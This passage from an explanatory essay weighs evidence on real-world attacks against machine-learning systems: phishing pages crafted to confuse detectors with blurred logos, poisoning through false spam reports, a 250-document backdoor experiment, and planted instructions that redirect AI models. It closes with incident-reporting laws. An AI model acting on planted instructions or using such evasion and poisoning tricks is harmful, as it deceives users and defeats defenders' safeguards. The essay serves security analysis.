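In most of the eight cases, Raff and colleagues thought that ordinary precautions would have done more than a resistant model. The Shanghai platform, for instance, could have required people to register in person and given them a cryptographic key. Cylance was an exception, because anyone could buy the product and study its model at home. Raff and colleagues also advised governments, banks and companies that supply models to many others to take resistance seriously now, and expected other companies to need it eventually as they fix their other weaknesses.

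### Phishing pages that a detector could not classify

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes a related argument about attackers' methods. A gradient lists, for each part of the input, how much a model's score would change if that part changed slightly. For the toy spam filter, it is the list of word weights. An attacker who has the gradient can work out which small changes will do most to fool the model, and many research attacks use it.

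Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for an attack that had used gradients and found none. They then obtained data from a security company whose detector used deep learning to recognise phishing pages, which imitate a bank's or shop's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about some 9,000 phishing pages. In their conference slides, they report that the vast majority simply looked different from anything in the training data.

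They examined a few of the others more closely. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) reused 100 of these pages in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* and describe tricks such as blurred logos and added background patterns. Phishers had known such tricks for decades and could use them without knowing anything about the model.

The 9,000 pages were cases the detector was uncertain about, which analysts had to sort by hand, so later papers are only partly right to say that the pages evaded it. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes how a detector of this kind works at an unnamed company. That detector treats a page as phishing if it has high confidence that the page imitates a known brand, lets the page through if its confidence is low, and sends pages in between to a human analyst.

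This seriously limits what the study can show about attackers' skill. An attacker who used gradients successfully would push a page's score well into the range that the detector treats as harmless, so the page would never reach the analysts. The study is therefore good evidence that crude tricks can confuse a commercial detector, but weak evidence that nobody uses better ones. Apruzzese and colleagues concede on their conference poster that real attackers may compute gradients without anyone being able to prove it.

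*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same sceptical argument about systems that detect intruders on computer networks. It adds that real attackers cannot see such a model's gradients and that outsiders are not meant to query it. However, it relies on earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of known attacks, so it does not independently confirm that lack.

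Attackers sometimes have the access they need, as the tests on Cylance and Proofpoint showed. Apruzzese and colleagues cite a 2021 study of mobile apps with built-in machine learning, in which 41% of the apps did not protect their models at all.

The effort required is a better explanation for the lack of sophisticated attacks. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, pointed out in 2022 that calculating an attack takes little effort, and that most of the work is in building a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving an obvious common mark. AI coding assistants have probably made such tools much easier to build since then, so his argument is weaker now.

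A 2021 phishing contest also showed that skilled attackers can succeed without using gradients. Teams had to get pages past a detector in as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts and submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers often measure an attack's efficiency by the number of attempts, but a criminal who is paid by results may prefer to finish sooner.

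A model is also rarely an attacker's only obstacle. Facebook's spam detection had four layers, and Apruzzese and colleagues report that the top ones could stop most attacks, sometimes without machine learning. Few events reached the last layer, where deep learning was most useful. The system also responded after a delay, so a spammer could not easily tell which change had worked.

A phishing page has to fool a person as well as the detector. Draganovic and colleagues tested 126 people on pages that had got past the stricter threshold of a real detector, without telling them the study was about phishing. Some pages fooled most participants, including IT experts, but most people easily recognised others. In tests with 470 people, Yuan and colleagues found that real evasive pages were easier to spot than ordinary phishing pages. These participants knew they were looking for phishing, so they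 probably did better than they would have at home.

A crude alteration can make a phishing attack more successful even if it makes the page less convincing. Suppose an ordinary phishing page gets past the detector 2% of the time and then fools half the people who see it, for an overall success rate of 1%. If a page with a blurred logo gets past the detector 40% of the time but fools only 20% of the people who see it, its overall success rate is 8%.

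### Poisoning and the effect of cheap methods

The sceptics' case is weakest on poisoning. Raff and colleagues found no example of black-box poisoning, in which the attacker doesn't need to know how the model works, but several cases were already public, including the false "not spam" reports at Hotmail and Gmail.

Raff and colleagues missed such cases partly because they left out attacks that relied on human effort alone, such as the one on Tay. That choice makes sense for judging whether companies need defences against attacks that other algorithms compute. It is much less useful for judging how likely outsiders are to tamper with a system's data, since a spammer with a million accounts can do that without any algorithm. The doctored antivirus files of 2012 and 2013 are harder to justify leaving out, because the attackers had altered thousands of programs.

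The Gmail reports only partly refute the sceptics, because it is unclear from Google's account whether any of the attempts succeeded. The antivirus cases are better evidence of damage.

The break-even rule also works poorly for poisoning attacks. It multiplies the cost of an attack by the share of inputs that are hostile, but a poisoner can stop once the model has learned from the false data. Every later input may still be affected, as in the Berkeley test of SpamBayes.

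Raff and colleagues suggest attaching a digital signature to each training example and its label, so that any later change becomes obvious. That would protect stored data from an intruder, but it would not help against Hotmail's false clicks or the resentful labellers in Grosse's survey, because a signature only shows that a label hasn't changed since it was supplied. Raff and colleagues accept that an attacker could get hired as a labeller, but expect this to be difficult if several people label each example.

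The backdoor experiment with 250 documents has also weakened the argument that such attacks are unrealistic because an attacker who must alter a lot of data would do better to spend the effort elsewhere. "Unrealistic" now looks too strong as a judgement of what is possible, but the record does not show that such attacks are common.

Attacks on what a model reads in use are the ones that have clearly become more common. Examples include the fake airline helplines, the "Summarize with AI" buttons and the planted instruction in the Cline case. A more resistant model would be useful in all these cases, but Raff and colleagues were right that simpler measures were available, such as taking phone numbers only from official sites or giving an assistant fewer permissions.

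Cheap methods can make the risk smaller or larger, depending on who faces it. Suppose a sophisticated attack costs $20,000, works 90% of the time and brings in $5,000 when it succeeds. Fraudsters won't use it, because it loses money. Now suppose a planted page costs $1 and works only once in 1,000 times, for the same reward. A fraudster who publishes 10,000 of them spends $10,000 and can expect ten successes, worth $50,000 in total, so fraudsters will use this method even though each page is much less likely to work.

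Simple attacks often have simple remedies, which is fairly good news for a company that takes basic precautions. But their simplicity increases the overall risk, because far more people can publish a page, or put on a wig as the ID.me fraudster did, than can compute a gradient. Nobody has shown that any of the losses described so far involved gradients.

### What the record leaves out

Attacks that work well are the least likely to be counted. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied phishing messages that had passed every layer of security at five companies over ten months. They had only the messages that recipients had recognised and reported, so the sample left out any that fooled the recipient or that the recipient deleted.

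The public record probably makes attackers look cruder than they are, because defenders discover a smaller share of sophisticated attacks. If defenders discovered 30% of 1,000 crude attacks and 2% of 100 sophisticated ones, the record would contain 300 crude attacks and two sophisticated ones. That is a ratio of 150 to 1, when the true ratio is 10 to 1. Crude attacks would still be the majority, as expected from the cost argument, but we can't tell from the public record how large that majority is.

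Many companies are also not looking for attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues quote interviews in which developers said they had never thought about securing their models, and a survey in which the general attitude to defences was "Why do so?" Such a company will probably mistake the effects of an attack for an ordinary fault. Conversely, the driving cases that Grosse and colleagues' respondents described might have been ordinary faults that looked like attacks.

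Companies that find an attack have reasons to keep quiet, since publicity can drive away customers and attract imitators. Draganovic and colleagues got their phishing pages only after signing a confidentiality agreement, and they call the company "Sigma". One person declined to take part in Grosse and colleagues' survey, citing confidentiality. Nine others declined because they felt they knew too little, had never encountered the subject or thought it irrelevant to their work. Their absence may have raised the survey's rate of attacks.

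Researchers and security vendors have the opposite incentive, because a new attack can lead to a publication or a sale. Apruzzese and colleagues examined all 88 papers on adversarial machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Of these, 89% tested only neural networks and 80% used standard benchmark datasets. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none of those included people's time. Such papers can be good science, but they are poor evidence of what criminals do.

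The same incentives affect forecasts. In 2020 the research company Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Nothing in the surveys or databases comes close to that figure, even allowing for many undetected attacks.

### Duties to report

Laws that require companies to report AI incidents could fill some of these gaps, but they mostly cover severe harm. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

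Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report such incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The European Commission gained the power to fine them a year later. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, have a separate duty to inform national authorities, normally within 15 days. Under the Act as passed, that duty would start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules it depends on. The delay would last until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI built into products such as medical devices.

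Most of the attacks in the public record would fall outside these duties regardless of date. Spam filters are not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The list also excludes face checks that only confirm a person's claimed identity, the kind the Shanghai group defeated. A false helpline number in a search summary could cost someone a few hundred euros and still fall well below the threshold for a serious incident.

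Since 1 January 2026, California has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office. They generally have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition mainly covers catastrophic risks, loss of control over a model, and theft or alteration of a model that leads to injury, so planted pages or false spam reports would rarely qualify.

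Older privacy law may cover more of these attacks. The EU's data protection regulation, which has applied since 2018, normally requires a company to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning that personal data has leaked. If criminals used a weakness like EchoLeak to steal customers' details, the company would have to report the theft, but the regulator would not have to publish how it happened.
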